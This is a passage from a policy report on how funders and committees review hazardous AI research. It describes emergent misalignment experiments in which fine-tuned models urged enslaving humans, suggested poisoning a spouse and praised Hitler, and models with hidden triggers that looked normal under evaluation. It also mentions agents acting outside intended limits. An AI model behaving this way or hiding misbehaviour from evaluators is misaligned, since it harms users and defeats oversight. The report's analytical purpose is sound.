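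The result of an experiment published in February 2025 was much harder to predict. Jan Betley of the nonprofit Truthful AI and colleagues wanted to study models that write insecure code, which hackers can exploit. They fine-tuned several language models, meaning they trained the finished models a little further, on 6,000 examples of such code, without any mention that the code was insecure. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that, when asked ordinary questions, a model based on OpenAI's GPT-4o said that AI should enslave humans and suggested that a user who was tired of their husband poison him. It gave answers like these about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger one, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. Betley called this effect, which the researchers named emergent misalignment,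 "a totally accidental finding".

Before publishing its results on an AI model trained on bad code, a research team asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various experimental results would be, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*. The respondents rated the actual results highly surprising, particularly the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans. A risk review would have been harder, because reviewers would have had to think of these results unprompted, while the respondents only had to recognise them as plausible.

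The control experiments make the case for a simple list look even weaker. The Decoder reports that the effect disappeared when the team used secure code. It also disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for educational purposes, even though the model's responses were unchanged. The hazard depended on a few words of context in the user's request, which a reviewer comparing only the code would not have seen.

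Later studies found the effect with data that nobody would list as dangerous. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers at Imperial College London produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in this area, even uses data with no malicious content. After a model was trained on unusual aesthetic preferences, 54 of its 918 coherent answers (5.9%) counted as misaligned.

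Misalignment also varied with model size. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is smaller than GPT-4o, gave misaligned answers less often, and the scaled-down GPT-4o mini gave none unless the researchers asked for code. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that misalignment increases with model size and that it began abruptly during training in three of six studies. A group that checked its data on a small model, or stopped checking halfway through training, could therefore have missed the misalignment.

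Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that researchers can predict emergent misalignment before training. They took 822 test questions and measured how close each one was to the planned training data in the original model's internal representation, the pattern of numbers it computes for a piece of text. Then they trained the model and had another AI score how evil its answers were. Questions closer to the training data drew more evil answers. The correlation between distance and evilness averaged -0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, where -1 would mean that the ranking by distance exactly reversed the ranking by evilness.

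This is a substantial result, although averaging the scores over groups of up to 20 questions probably makes the relationship look stronger than it is for single questions. Its use to a reviewer is limited, because Li and colleagues used four datasets that other researchers had already found to cause the problem. They predicted where misalignment would appear, not whether a new dataset would cause it. The measurement also requires the data and the model, which a group may not have when it applies for a grant, so it would better suit a check just before training begins.

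The effect may also be less robust than the first reports suggested. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that it depended heavily on minor features of the training data. In those experiments, a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. Li and colleagues found that rewriting the same content in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average. A reviewer in 2024 would therefore have needed to foresee an effect whose strength specialists still dispute.

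### How far better criteria can help

Reviewers of a general AI method don't know which outcome to discuss, and careful drafting of the criteria cannot solve that problem. Biologists, by contrast, mostly disagree about how likely a known outcome is and how bad it would be. Defenders of risk review can still reply that biologists manage with imprecise criteria, so review doesn't require precise ones. ASM (2026), the American Society for Microbiology's statement on the new US policy, objects to the policy's breadth but still supports robust oversight of pathogen research.

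Researchers can also measure some AI hazards directly. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, such as whether it finds software flaws or helps a novice plan an experiment. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, writes that there are many strategies for reducing uncertainty about whether a particular AI system will be misused for a specific purpose. These strategies work well when reviewers have both a system and a purpose in mind. The biology test is a capability evaluation, and AI developers could use its results to decide which safeguards a model needs. But when the training method is only a proposal, reviewers have no particular system or misuse to assess.

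Evaluations also find only what someone has thought to test. When Betley's team asked the model trained on insecure code for a napalm recipe, it refused. An evaluator who checked only whether it refused dangerous requests might have passed it, even though it could recommend an overdose of sleeping pills to a user who said they were bored. The team also trained models that misbehaved only when a particular trigger appeared in the user's text. An evaluator who did not know the trigger would have found nothing wrong, because the models seemed normal without it.

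The most promising reply is that a criterion can name consequences instead of topics, as the US biology policy does. In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) proposed redefining biology's criteria for dual-use research of concern to fit language models. Hanke and colleagues have since developed a more detailed scheme for biological AI models. A model would need review before development if its makers could reasonably expect it to have a "capability of concern", such as predicting how a virus might escape immunity, or if they planned to train it on sensitive pathogen data.

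The scheme works because many biological models have a narrow purpose. EVEScape, for example, was built to predict which mutations let a virus evade the immune system. Its developers knew this purpose before they trained it, and Hanke and colleagues want researchers to assume their models will work. That makes the hazard easier to identify than in much laboratory work, where the organism may do something nobody intended. Biological foundation models serve many purposes, so their dangerous abilities are harder to foresee.

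The rule about data helps with those. It uses five proposed Biosecurity Data Levels, which rank datasets by how much they could contribute to harmful AI abilities, and any data above the lowest level would trigger a review. Like a list, it lets a researcher look up a dataset without forecasting anything. The rule would not have caught emergent misalignment, where the data were ordinary code and advice. It would also become less reliable if the invented training method succeeded, because models might then learn dangerous skills from small amounts of data that nobody had classified.

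Hanke and colleagues admit that experts could disagree about what is "reasonably anticipated". They suggest having two independent reviewers assess each case and keeping an anonymised register of decisions so that people can see how others handled similar ones. They also acknowledge that a principal investigator might not flag a model if doing so could cost money or endanger future funding. The scheme has no scoring system, and nobody has yet shown that it works in practice. Hanke and colleagues expect it to catch only a small fraction of biological models, which would keep the burden low if they are right.

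Some scholars focus on review procedures for research whose consequences nobody can name. In *Assessing dual use risks in AI research*, Brenneis (2025) recommends assessing risks early, using checklists, pre-registering studies, and adapting medicine's model of ethics committees to AI. Pre-registration means recording a study's plan before carrying it out, so a committee could later see where the work departed from it. In *Conceptualizing dual use*, Hähnel argues that a combination of factors makes something dual-use, and proposes classifying risks along three dimensions instead of sorting projects into dangerous and safe. With a graded scale, reviewers would at least not have to label a training method either harmless or "of concern".

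Funders could also use what Hanke and colleagues call "if-then" commitments. Before training a model, its developers agree what they will do if an evaluation gives a certain result. They might promise to give only vetted users access if the finished model can predict successful variants of viruses outside its training data. The invented training group could promise to check whether its method restores abilities that other developers removed by filtering data and, if it does, to talk to the funder before releasing the code. The reviewer would need to think of a useful question, but would not have to predict the answer.

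### When AI agents do the research

All of these procedures work only if research is slow enough for people to review. The American board has 90 days to consider a proposal, and university committees need to review an approved project only once a year. AI agents can already search the literature, write and run code, analyse the results and choose what to try next. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* describes how teams of agents speed up these stages, and argues that human peer reviewers cannot keep up with systems that produce plausible manuscripts in large numbers. In computational research, agents could finish a project and start several others before a committee had finished reading the first proposal.

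A proposal for research by AI agents would be less informative than one from a human group. A human group usually describes the experiments it intends to do, but agents may be given only a goal, such as making training more efficient, and may change their plan many times a day. A reviewer who approved the original plan would know little about the work that followed.

One response is to review the agents instead of each project. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* recommends evaluating agents before deployment and restricting dangerous capabilities. For agents that can start physical experiments, it calls for explicit limits on their actions, records of what they did, and points at which a human must approve the next step. It considers loose instructions in ordinary language inadequate because agents have acted outside their intended limits. These controls suit hazards that involve a recognisable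 action, such as ordering DNA or connecting to an outside network, but they would do little about a hazardous idea that emerged from thousands of harmless-looking training runs.

AI agents might be better or worse than people at noticing something odd. Betley's team found emergent misalignment by following a series of hunches. After the team's model rated its own alignment at 40 out of 100, Betley mentioned this to his wife, the computer scientist Anna Sztyber-Betley, who suggested a question to ask it. Agents told to improve a coding score would have no particular reason to ask a model about its wishes, but they could ask every model they trained thousands of unrelated questions, which few human groups have the patience to do.

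Speed also weakens rules for stopping work, such as the biology policy's 24-hour reporting deadline. If agents run hundreds of experiments in that time, the halt has to be automatic, and someone has to decide beforehand which results should trigger it.

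## Risk conditions on grants for AI research

A funder can require applicants to look for hazards in their AI research before it pays them, even if it cannot list those hazards in advance. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) has done this since 2020. Before HAI releases a grant, the researchers must complete the Ethics and Society Review, in which a panel of professors considers the harm their project could do to society. The panel reviews every project HAI wants to fund, so HAI doesn't need a criterion for deciding which projects are dangerous enough to review.

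### How Stanford's review works

Researchers submit a statement of about one page with their proposal. Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, which gives instructions to applicants, recommends the same structure for each risk. The researchers describe what could go wrong once the work leaves the laboratory, give a principle that anyone in their field should follow to reduce the risk, and commit to a specific measure in their own design. For example, employers or authoritarian governments could use a sensing algorithm for surveillance. The principle is that the people being sensed should have control, and the researchers commit to running the algorithm on the user's own device and keeping the data there.

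The organisers added the part about commitments after problems in the early rounds. Bernstein and colleagues report that researchers tended to name a possible harm and then argue that it was unlikely. Others wrote about risks to the participants in their studies, which the ethics board handles. Unlike the attestations that US agencies require in biology, the Stanford statement does not include a certification that a hazard is absent.

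HAI first judges the proposals on merit and sends the panel only those it would like to fund. At least two panellists read each proposal, one who knows the broad field and one from elsewhere in the university, perhaps philosophy, history or medicine. Each panellist scores the proposal for concern from 1 to 5 and writes comments. The researchers see only the comments. The panel then meets to discuss the most worrying or difficult proposals, decides which researchers must reply to its comments, and lets the rest go ahead.

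Panellists write their first comments anonymously because they are reviewing their colleagues. Researchers who have to reply correspond with the panel's chairs, who consult the panellists and write back. According to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, the exchanges take one to two weeks. The panel then sends HAI a recommendation, and HAI releases the money. If the panel and the researchers cannot agree, HAI's leadership decides, so the panel can delay a grant but not veto it.

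In the first year, a group from medicine and electrical engineering wanted to measure stress at work with noninvasive sensors. They recognised that oppressive employers and governments might use the technology to monitor people, but promised only to take privacy seriously. When the panel asked for specific design features, the researchers described how they would protect data but did not address what might happen after a company commercialised the technology. They eventually promised to explain the privacy features, and why these matter, in every paper from the project. The panel accepted this, although it is a modest safeguard because it depends on other developers reading the papers and choosing to copy the design.

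The other group planned to build models for analysing remote sensing data, such as satellite images, for use in sustainability work. They argued that the project would add little risk because states that want mass surveillance already have the resources to collect the data for such models. The panellists replied that this assumed malicious users would prefer other datasets, and that naming a misuse does nothing to prevent it. These were good objections, but the panel did not require the group to answer them.

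### What the first-year study found

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, six for large grants and 35 for seed grants. It asked for a reply from the researchers on all six large projects and on ten of the seed projects (29%). Three of those seed projects went through more than one round. The panel eventually supported all 41 proposals.

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers of the 35 seed projects and received answers from 23 projects (66%). They also arranged interviews with 16 researchers from 15 projects. Everyone who answered the survey was willing to go through the review again, but 37% of those who had not had to reply to the panel would go through it again only if a funder required it. This is a good argument for making the review compulsory, since a voluntary one would have missed these people.

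Of the survey respondents, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project, though the sample was small (95% confidence interval: 37% to 77%). The figure was not much higher, at 67%, among those who had exchanged replies with the panel, so much of the influence may come from writing the statement and reading the first comments. One engineer described a team setting aside two hours for "coming up with bad ways of using this technology" because they did not want to embarrass themselves in front of the panel.

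The interviews suggest a smaller effect. Only four of the 16 interviewees could name something they had changed, although one of their teams was considering a large change, making privacy its main research question. Six more expected the review to shape their work later, and five thought it had changed nothing. The last interviewee said the panel's comments might have made a difference, but they concerned data the team had already collected, even though the review came before funding.

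The panel identified risks more often than it suggested ways to reduce them. For 26 of the 35 seed projects, panellists raised at least one issue that the researchers had not mentioned. This supports the view that researchers overlook risks that outsiders can see, although nobody tested whether the additional risks were serious. Panellists suggested ways to reduce a risk for only six projects and a possible collaborator for two. A medical researcher complained that the review had not helped the team decide whether the benefits outweighed the harms. Several interviewees wanted more specific questions and more examples.

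These results rely on researchers' own reports at one university, with no comparison group of similar projects that skipped the review. Bernstein and colleagues also had no record of the researchers' attitudes before the review, and a few participants had chosen this grant programme because of it. The interviews took place between December 2020 and February 2021, when many projects had barely begun, so they could not show whether researchers kept their promises. The study is reasonable evidence that researchers will put up with a compulsory review and that it makes many of them consider more risks, but it is unknown whether the review made any project less harmful.

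### How the review has changed

By November 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, worth more than $67 million. Stanford HAI (2024) gave these figures in a letter to the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US government's general funder of basic science. The organisers had also responded to the complaints about vague instructions with a new template, which listed common concerns and included specific questions, such as whose interests the project excluded and what could go wrong if the tool malfunctioned in use.

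The organisers now classify the risks in every proposal and in the panel's comments. The most common is bias, which came up in 80% of HAI's projects. Deliberate misuse came up in 61%, and worsening inequality in 60%. In the first year, researchers mentioned dual use in ten of the 35 seed proposals and panellists raised it in eight, so it came up in at most about half of the projects. The increase may reflect the spread of generative AI. It may also come from the instructions, because people who read that misuse is a common risk are more likely to write about it.

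The examples in the instructions helped at least one team recognise a serious security hazard in its proposed algorithm for predicting how toxic new chemicals would be. The researchers saw that someone could use it to find poisons, much as others had shown with the drug-design model in 2022. They promised to publicise the tool's proper uses and to monitor how people used it. The panel thought these measures were inadequate for a tool so attractive to malicious users.

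The team then consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, and concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate. When the team came back to the panel for help, the organisers started work on a framework for dealing with the misuse of AI in biomedicine. The episode shows the value of a review that allows continued discussion, and that a panel of generalists can recognise a hazard without knowing how to address it.

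The review is still a condition of HAI's grants. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, a call for proposals due in August 2026, offers about 25 grants of up to $75,000 each and requires the one-page statement. It also lists the review's recommendations among the criteria for selecting projects. This could weaken the review, because applicants who think the panel's opinion may decide who wins have a reason to play down the risks. The organisers want panellists to coach researchers, but have had trouble stopping panellists from behaving like referees. The threat of losing the money is also limited, since an established group may be able to find $75,000 elsewhere.

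### What the AI Safety Fund requires

The AI Safety Fund, a programme of more than $10 million that began in October 2023, pays for safety research. Such research often involves testing or building something dangerous. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* lists the fund's backers as the four companies that founded the Forum, an industry body (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI), and several philanthropic partners.

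The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on biosecurity, a request for proposals published in November 2024, offered grants of roughly $350,000 to $600,000. Among other things, it invited researchers to test language models' knowledge of where laboratories store viruses that could cause a pandemic, how those laboratories protect them, and how to get around controls on restricted substances. The answers to such a test would themselves be a data hazard.

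Applicants had to explain how they would store sensitive data and results and who would have access to them. They also needed a clear protocol for identifying and managing "security-sensitive findings", particularly unexpected ones. This requirement suits AI research well because researchers can meet it without predicting their results. Betley's team could not have predicted emergent misalignment, but it could have named the people who would decide what to publish if an experiment produced something alarming. However, the fund let applicants decide what the protocol contained and did not specify whom they should tell or when they should stop.

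The fund preferred open-source release, and applicants who wanted to limit access because release might cause harm or compromise privacy had to justify the restriction. Evaluators would then judge how well the proposal balanced openness against safety. Requiring researchers to justify withholding material is a sensible default for most software, but a poor one for a list of questions and answers about stealing pathogens, where those who want to publish should have to justify doing so.

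The fund used nearly identical wording in an *RFP* (2024) on cybersecurity the same month and in another *RFP* (2024) on AI agents in December. Ethics and access were two of the eight criteria in each, alongside others such as impact and technical qualifications. None of the three calls makes a good answer on security a requirement for funding.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that 11 of more than 100 proposals won grants, worth over $5 million in total. One project, by the nonprofit SecureBio, tests whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. The Forum mentions a "rigorous review process" but does not explain how much the security criteria affected the selection.

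The Meridian Institute, which had run the fund, announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over. The fund had promised applicants that it was independent of its backers and that criticizing them would not count against a proposal. That promise is harder to rely on now that the AI companies' association manages the money. A researcher who finds a serious weakness in a member company's model may have to discuss it with a funder that the company helped to found.

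### What the UK's Alignment Project requires

The Alignment Project is a £15 million fund for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government, supports it together with other governments, companies and charities. One of the fund's priorities is research on preventing AI systems from doing dangerous things even when they try to.

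The Alignment Project's *Application Guidance*, written for the first round in 2025, has no separate question about information hazards or misuse. Applicants begin with an expression of interest describing the problem, the planned results, the team and the budget. Assessors judge whether the project is relevant, feasible, innovative and useful, and whether the team can deliver it. Risk appears only under feasibility, where assessors consider "potential risks and mitigation strategies" alongside the timetable, the budget and the methods, so most applicants would probably write about what could make the project fail. The guidance also tells them to explain how they will share their findings.

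Hazards could still come up later. The funders assign each shortlisted applicant an expert, called a Research Sponsor, who might well notice a dangerous experiment during the four weeks they spend developing the full application together. A panel that does not include the sponsor then assesses the application. Applicants write the full proposal on a separate template, which may contain a question about misuse. But someone who prepared an application from the guidance alone would have no reason to think about hazards.

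Successful applicants then sign a contract. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) uses its *Grant Funding Agreement* as the template for projects it funds, and the other funders may use different terms. The agreement includes no hazard review and does not require approval before publication, but several of its general clauses affect what a group can do with a dangerous result.

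The group can normally publish its own results without asking the department, and it can charge the cost of publishing them to the grant. The confidentiality clause forbids the group to disclose the department's confidential information without written consent. Confidential information includes anything the parties develop during the project, but the duty applies only to information belonging to the department, and under another clause the group owns the material it produces. It is less clear whether the group needs consent to publish results that government staff helped to produce.

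Under the intellectual property clause, the group gives the department an irrevocable licence to use all the project's material in support of other projects, including by publishing it and licensing it to others. If the group decided that its code for defeating a safety monitor was too dangerous to release, the department would still have the right to publish the code to support other projects, and the template gives the group no way to object. A government body concerned with security is unlikely to do this.

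The department also reviews each grant every month by default, and it can change the project, reduce the money or end the agreement with 30 working days' notice. It could use these general powers to stop work that had become dangerous, but only if it knew about the danger. The group has to report anything that delays or interferes with the project or could damage its reputation or the department's, but this does not clearly cover an experiment that succeeds and produces a hazardous result. Monthly contact with specialists may partly close this gap, and a one-sentence requirement to report hazardous findings would close most of it.

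ARIA, the British government's agency for ambitious research, also backs the project. Its *Standard Grant Agreement* requires a group to get written permission to change what it is working on and to obey safety and environmental laws, including those for laboratories. The permission rule gives ARIA a chance to consider the risks of a new direction, but not those of an unexpected result from work it has already approved.

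### Ethics and security checks in Horizon Europe

The European Union asks much more detailed questions. Applicants to Horizon Europe, its main research programme, must complete an ethics self-assessment to be eligible for funding, according to *Research ethics in Horizon Europe*, a guide from the Technical University of Denmark. The first question in the section on AI is whether the project involves developing, deploying or using AI at all. This criterion is so broad that it covers a biologist who uses a commercial image classifier as well as a group training a new model.

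Those who answer yes have to explain the ethical risks and how they will reduce them. According to the July 2021 version of the European Commission's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment*, they may also need a detailed risk assessment and a risk mitigation plan covering the period after deployment. Further questions concern discrimination, the influence of AI on human decisions, and harm to society or the environment. The question about harm covers intended applications and "plausible alternative uses", so it includes dual use. But its examples, such as mass surveillance and effects on democracy and jobs, are unlikely to make an applicant think of a cyberattack.

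Applicants who cannot yet identify the risks of their AI system are told to describe the procedure they will use to detect, assess and address problems later, or explain why they don't need one. Like an if-then commitment, this suits general methods whose misuses nobody can list in advance. But explaining why no procedure is needed can be an easy way to avoid writing one, so the value of this option depends on how critically someone reads the explanation.

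The March 2021 version of the European Commission's guide, *How to complete your ethics self-assessment*, has a section on the misuse of results in any field. Applicants consider whether their methods or knowledge could cause harm if someone modified or enhanced them, and whether they could serve an unethical purpose. If there is cause for concern, applicants must assess the risk and explain how they will prevent misuse. The Commission suggests measures such as working with dummy data, appointing an independent ethics board and publishing only part of the results.

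Applicants use a separate form, the Security Issues Table, to report knowledge or technology that criminals or terrorists could adapt, which then goes through a security screening. The university group from earlier, which wants to train a model to find flaws in old software, would describe the model's effects on society on the ethics form and its usefulness to hackers on the security form. Specialists can then judge each question, but there might be no reviewers who consider the whole project. To prevent gaps, the Commission tells applicants to use the ethics form for anything the security form does not cover.

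According to the European Commission's *Ethics in Horizon Europe* (2022), two ethics experts read the full text of most shortlisted proposals, along with the applicants' self-assessments, after the scientific evaluation. They skip proposals that an earlier check found free of ethics issues and those that go straight to a fuller assessment. They refer serious or complex cases to that fuller assessment. They can also clear a project but require an ethics adviser, regular reports or later checks.

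An independent reading matters because applicants may not declare a problem. In Horizon 2020, the previous programme, only applicants who declared an ethics issue had to submit an ethics annex, according to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts*. Staff at the European Research Council, which funds individual scientists, therefore checked the proposals that raised no immediate issue to see whether outside experts should read them.

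The EU guidance on deceptive AI could make some safety research harder to fund. In March 2021 the Commission warned that it might be unable to fund certain kinds of AI, including systems that risk deceiving or manipulating people. A project that trains a deceptive model to learn how to detect deception would fit that description. The July version still called such systems inherently problematic but dropped the warning about funding, so reviewers have more room to consider the purpose of a deceptive model.

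### The funders compared

The table lists the four sets of conditions. The entries for the Alignment Project cover its 2025 guidance and the British government's own contract.

| Funder | What applicants must provide | When reviewers consider it | Who decides | What happens if reviewers object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | A one-page statement of risks to society, with design commitments | After merit review and before HAI releases the money | A faculty panel recommends and HAI decides | The panel asks for changes; HAI's leadership settles disagreements and can refuse the grant |
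| AI Safety Fund | A protocol for security-sensitive and unexpected findings, and reasons for any limit on access | During assessment of the proposal | The fund, after its evaluators apply eight criteria | The proposal does worse in the competition; the calls describe no separate procedure |
| The Alignment Project | No separate answer on misuse; assessors consider risks under feasibility | At both stages of the application | A panel and the individual funders | The guidance describes no separate procedure; the department can later change or end its grants |
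| Horizon Europe (European Commission) | An ethics self-assessment with questions on AI, and a security form | After the scientific evaluation | Ethics experts screen the proposal, and a separate screening covers security | The experts order a fuller assessment, or require an adviser, reports or checks |

Projects that lost funding because of these conditions are hard to find. Stanford's panel supported every proposal it reviewed in the first year. The 2024 letter says that the panel tells the funder when a project's risks outweigh its benefits, but the letter does not say how often this has happened. The AI Safety Fund rejected about nine in ten proposals and did not publish its reasons. A review that refuses few projects may still be effective, because researchers may fix the problems or decide not to apply. But without published refusals or examples of required changes, other applicants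 cannot learn where the limits are.

The conditions also differ in what happens after the award. Stanford's organisers planned to review each project again when the researchers send their annual report to the funder. The European Commission tells researchers to contact it immediately if an unexpected ethical issue arises. Both arrangements depend on researchers noticing and reporting problems. The AI Safety Fund at least requires its grantees to plan for this before they start.

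### Whether a national funder could do the same

Stanford's model requires at least two professors to read every proposal, which is manageable for a few dozen projects a year. A national agency would need a version that takes less reviewer time. In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, Congress directed the NSF to take ethical, social, safety and security considerations into account when it evaluates proposals. Two years later, the agency was still asking for advice on how to do this, according to the American Educational Research Association (AERA (2024)).

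The NSF already judges proposals on their "broader impacts" as well as their scientific merit. But *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* argued in 2021 that applicants have little incentive to mention negative effects, because funders word such criteria almost entirely in terms of public benefit. In its letter, the Stanford group recommended asking directly about potential harm and adding one or two suitable reviewers to the NSF's existing panels. This might take less time than creating a separate process.

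That would be cheaper, but it would lose one of the best features of Stanford's original design, in which researchers discussed the risks after HAI had decided it liked the project. NSF applicants would have to disclose the risks while competing for the money, and a candid applicant might lose to one who mentioned none. The Stanford group's proposed criteria would partly correct for this, because reviewers would also score how well qualified a team is to assess and reduce the harm its work might do. An applicant who overlooked an obvious misuse should then score badly, as long as a reviewer spotted it.

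## Review committees for AI research in China and Germany

China and Germany have standing committees at the institutions that do the research. These committees can examine a project regardless of who pays for it, whereas a funder's conditions bind only the researchers who want its money. The Chinese government requires AI researchers, including those at companies, to apply to such a committee. In Germany, research institutions set up the committees themselves, and consulting one is mostly voluntary.

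### Which AI projects China covers

Ten Chinese government bodies, led by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, adopted trial measures on the ethics review of AI research on 20 March 2026, according to *China* (2026), an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of technology regulation. The ministry announced the measures on 3 April, Xinhua reported in *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026).

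Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) includes an unofficial English translation of the rules. They cover any AI research or development in China that could raise ethical problems for people's dignity, lives or health, for public order, or for the environment and sustainable development. This screening criterion is very broad because it sets no minimum for how likely or serious the risk must be.

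Universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies are responsible for reviewing their own AI work. Institutions without an adequate committee and researchers who belong to no institution must use a service centre, a review body that works under government supervision. As written, the rules therefore cover a lone developer working at home, whom funders' conditions would not affect.

Researchers in China still decide first whether their own work needs review. The country's general measures on research ethics, issued in 2023, apply to anything the AI measures do not cover. The general measures, published in translation by CSET as *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025), require researchers to assess the risks of their own work and apply for review if it falls within the scope. A group that wrongly decides its training method poses no ethical risk will not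 apply, so a committee may never review its work. Other people can report violations, but the measures do not provide for random audits like those the American biology board may carry out.

### From the application to the decision

Suppose the university group that wants to train a model to find flaws in old software is in Shanghai. Its leader submits a plan, a risk assessment with emergency plans, and a signed promise to follow the rules on ethics and research integrity. The plan describes the group's aims, members and funding, how the algorithm works, where the data come from, how the group will test the model, and what it expects to produce and for whom. The risk assessment considers the "expected application" of the technology, and the group must also explain how it will monitor and reduce the risks.

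The university's committee must have at least seven members, including some from other institutions, and between them they must know about AI, its applications, ethics and law. At least five must attend the meeting. Under the 2023 measures, two-thirds of those present must support a decision, which means four votes if only five people come. The committee concentrates on six matters:

- Human well-being: whether the project has scientific and social value, and whether its risks are reasonable given its benefits.
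- Fairness: whether the choice of training data and the design of the system guard against bias, discrimination and exploitation.
- Controllability: whether the system can cope with extreme conditions and interference, whether users can intervene, and whether the group has plans for monitoring and emergencies.
- Transparency: whether the group reasonably discloses the system's purpose, logic and potential risks, and uses effective methods to make it explainable.
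- Accountability: whether logs allow someone to trace what happened at each stage, and whether the staff are qualified.
- Privacy: whether the group protects private data when it collects, stores and uses them.

The committee has 30 days from accepting the application to approve the project, approve it with changes or reject it, but it can take longer for complex cases. An applicant who disagrees has three working days to appeal to the same committee, which must issue a new decision within seven working days if it finds the grounds sufficient.

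A committee can use a simplified procedure, in which as few as two members can decide, for projects that are no riskier than everyday life, minor changes to an approved plan, and follow-up reviews of projects that have not changed much. If a member objects or has doubts, or the members disagree, the case goes to the full procedure. The committee chooses the procedure after reading the applicant's documents, so an applicant who understates the risk may get the simplified review.

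### The list of projects that need a second review

Some projects also need approval from a panel of outside experts. An annex to the 2026 measures lists three types:

- systems that integrate humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
- models, applications and systems that can influence public opinion, mobilise people or steer social consciousness;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or personal health.

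The 2026 list consists of three AI activities carried over from the 2023 measures with no change of substance. The 2023 list covered all of science and included four other activities in biology and medicine, such as altering human germ cells and testing invasive brain-computer interfaces on patients. The industry and science ministries are supposed to adjust the 2026 list as needed, but they do not appear to have published another version since April.

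The list does not include cyberattacks, the design of pathogens or the release of model weights. The Chinese word for "safety" in the last item, *anquan*, also means "security", so a committee might decide that the item covers an AI agent that breaks into networks by itself. The Shanghai group's model would be harder to fit under that item if the model only reported flaws to a human. However, a group building a chatbot to study political persuasion would probably need the second review.

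The institution applies for this review after its own committee has approved the project. Centrally owned companies and institutions directly under central state bodies apply to the relevant ministry, and everyone else applies to the provincial authorities. The panel includes at least five respected specialists in the field, as well as experts in subjects such as ethics and law, and members may not review a decision by their own committee. Two-thirds of the panel must agree on an opinion, which should reach the institution within 30 days. The institution's committee then bases its final decision on that opinion.

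The panel judges whether the committee's opinion complied with the rules and was reasonable. Under the 2023 measures, it must also consider the needs of technological development and the state of Chinese science. A panel could use this instruction to excuse a risk in a field where China wants to catch up.

China already requires developers to register or get approval for some recommendation algorithms, deepfake tools and generative AI services. If officials check ethical compliance as part of that process, the project may skip the expert panel. In its explanation of the measures, the ministry describes this exemption as a way to reduce the burden on companies. As a result, a university prototype that nobody has to register would still go before the panel, even though a chatbot with millions of users could skip it.

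Committees review approved projects at least every 12 months, or every six months if the projects are on the list. Project leaders must promptly report any change in the risks, and the committee can suspend or end the work. A listed project must go through both reviews again if its risks change significantly.

### What the Chinese measures leave out

The Shanghai group could do well on almost all six matters. Its model might be reliable, well documented and trained on public code that contains no personal data. A criminal could still use the weights. The committee could consider misuse when it weighs risks against benefits, but the measures give it no detailed test for doing so. The committee does not have to estimate who might misuse the results or what the marginal risk would be, or decide whether the group should publish its code. The required risk assessment helps little, because it concerns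 expected applications, which would not include a criminal's use.

The AI measures also contain little about publication. The 2023 measures require applicants to state how they will announce their results, but the AI measures omit this from their list of application documents. Applicants whose projects are on the expert-review list still have to provide this statement, because the outside panel receives the documents required by the 2023 measures. For other projects, the committee may have to ask applicants for it.

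SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026), a briefing for European standards bodies, notes that the new measures contain no penalties of their own, so officials must punish violations under laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. The 2023 measures list specific violations, such as forging documents, starting without approval and going beyond what the committee approved, but they also leave the penalties to other laws. Researchers therefore cannot tell from either set of measures what penalty they would face for skipping a review.

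### How the Chinese committees work in practice

Little is known about how the committees work in practice. In May 2026 the ministry began a pilot programme in the provinces and cities that host national zones for AI innovation, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). Participants are to help institutions set up committees, explore how to build service centres, carry out reviews and turn their experience into technical standards. This suggests the ministry is still working out how to run the system it has made compulsory.

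In *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines*, Zhu (2026) quotes several Chinese experts on the measures, including Wei Yiming, who chairs an expert committee on research ethics for the industrial and information technology sector. Wei wants institutions to turn abstract ethical principles into measurable technical indicators. Without them, two committees could easily reach different decisions about the same model.

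There appear to be no public figures on how many AI projects the committees have reviewed, changed or rejected. Institutions must report on their committee's work to a national registration platform by 31 March each year, so the first reports covering the AI measures are due in 2027, but the measures do not require anyone to publish the reports.

### How Germany's committees began

The German system, like the American one, grew out of the dispute over bird flu research. *Militärforschung* (2026), an interview with the physician Britta Siegmund, dates the public debate to two gain-of-function papers in 2012. In June 2014, the German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's main funder of university research, and the Leopoldina, its national academy of sciences, published joint recommendations on research that could be misused. The two organizations revised the recommendations in November 2022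 (DFG, *Development of the Topic*).

*Scientific Freedom and Security Interests in Times of Geopolitical Polarisation* (Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert, 2024), the joint committee's fifth report, explains why the two organisations prefer self-governance to more law. They believe that legislation can control the risks of research only to a limited extent, because methods keep changing and researchers can rarely predict results with certainty. This argument applies particularly well to AI, although unpredictable results are as much of a problem for a committee of professors as for a legislator. The professors' advantage is that they can consider each case separately and change their approach without waiting for a new law.

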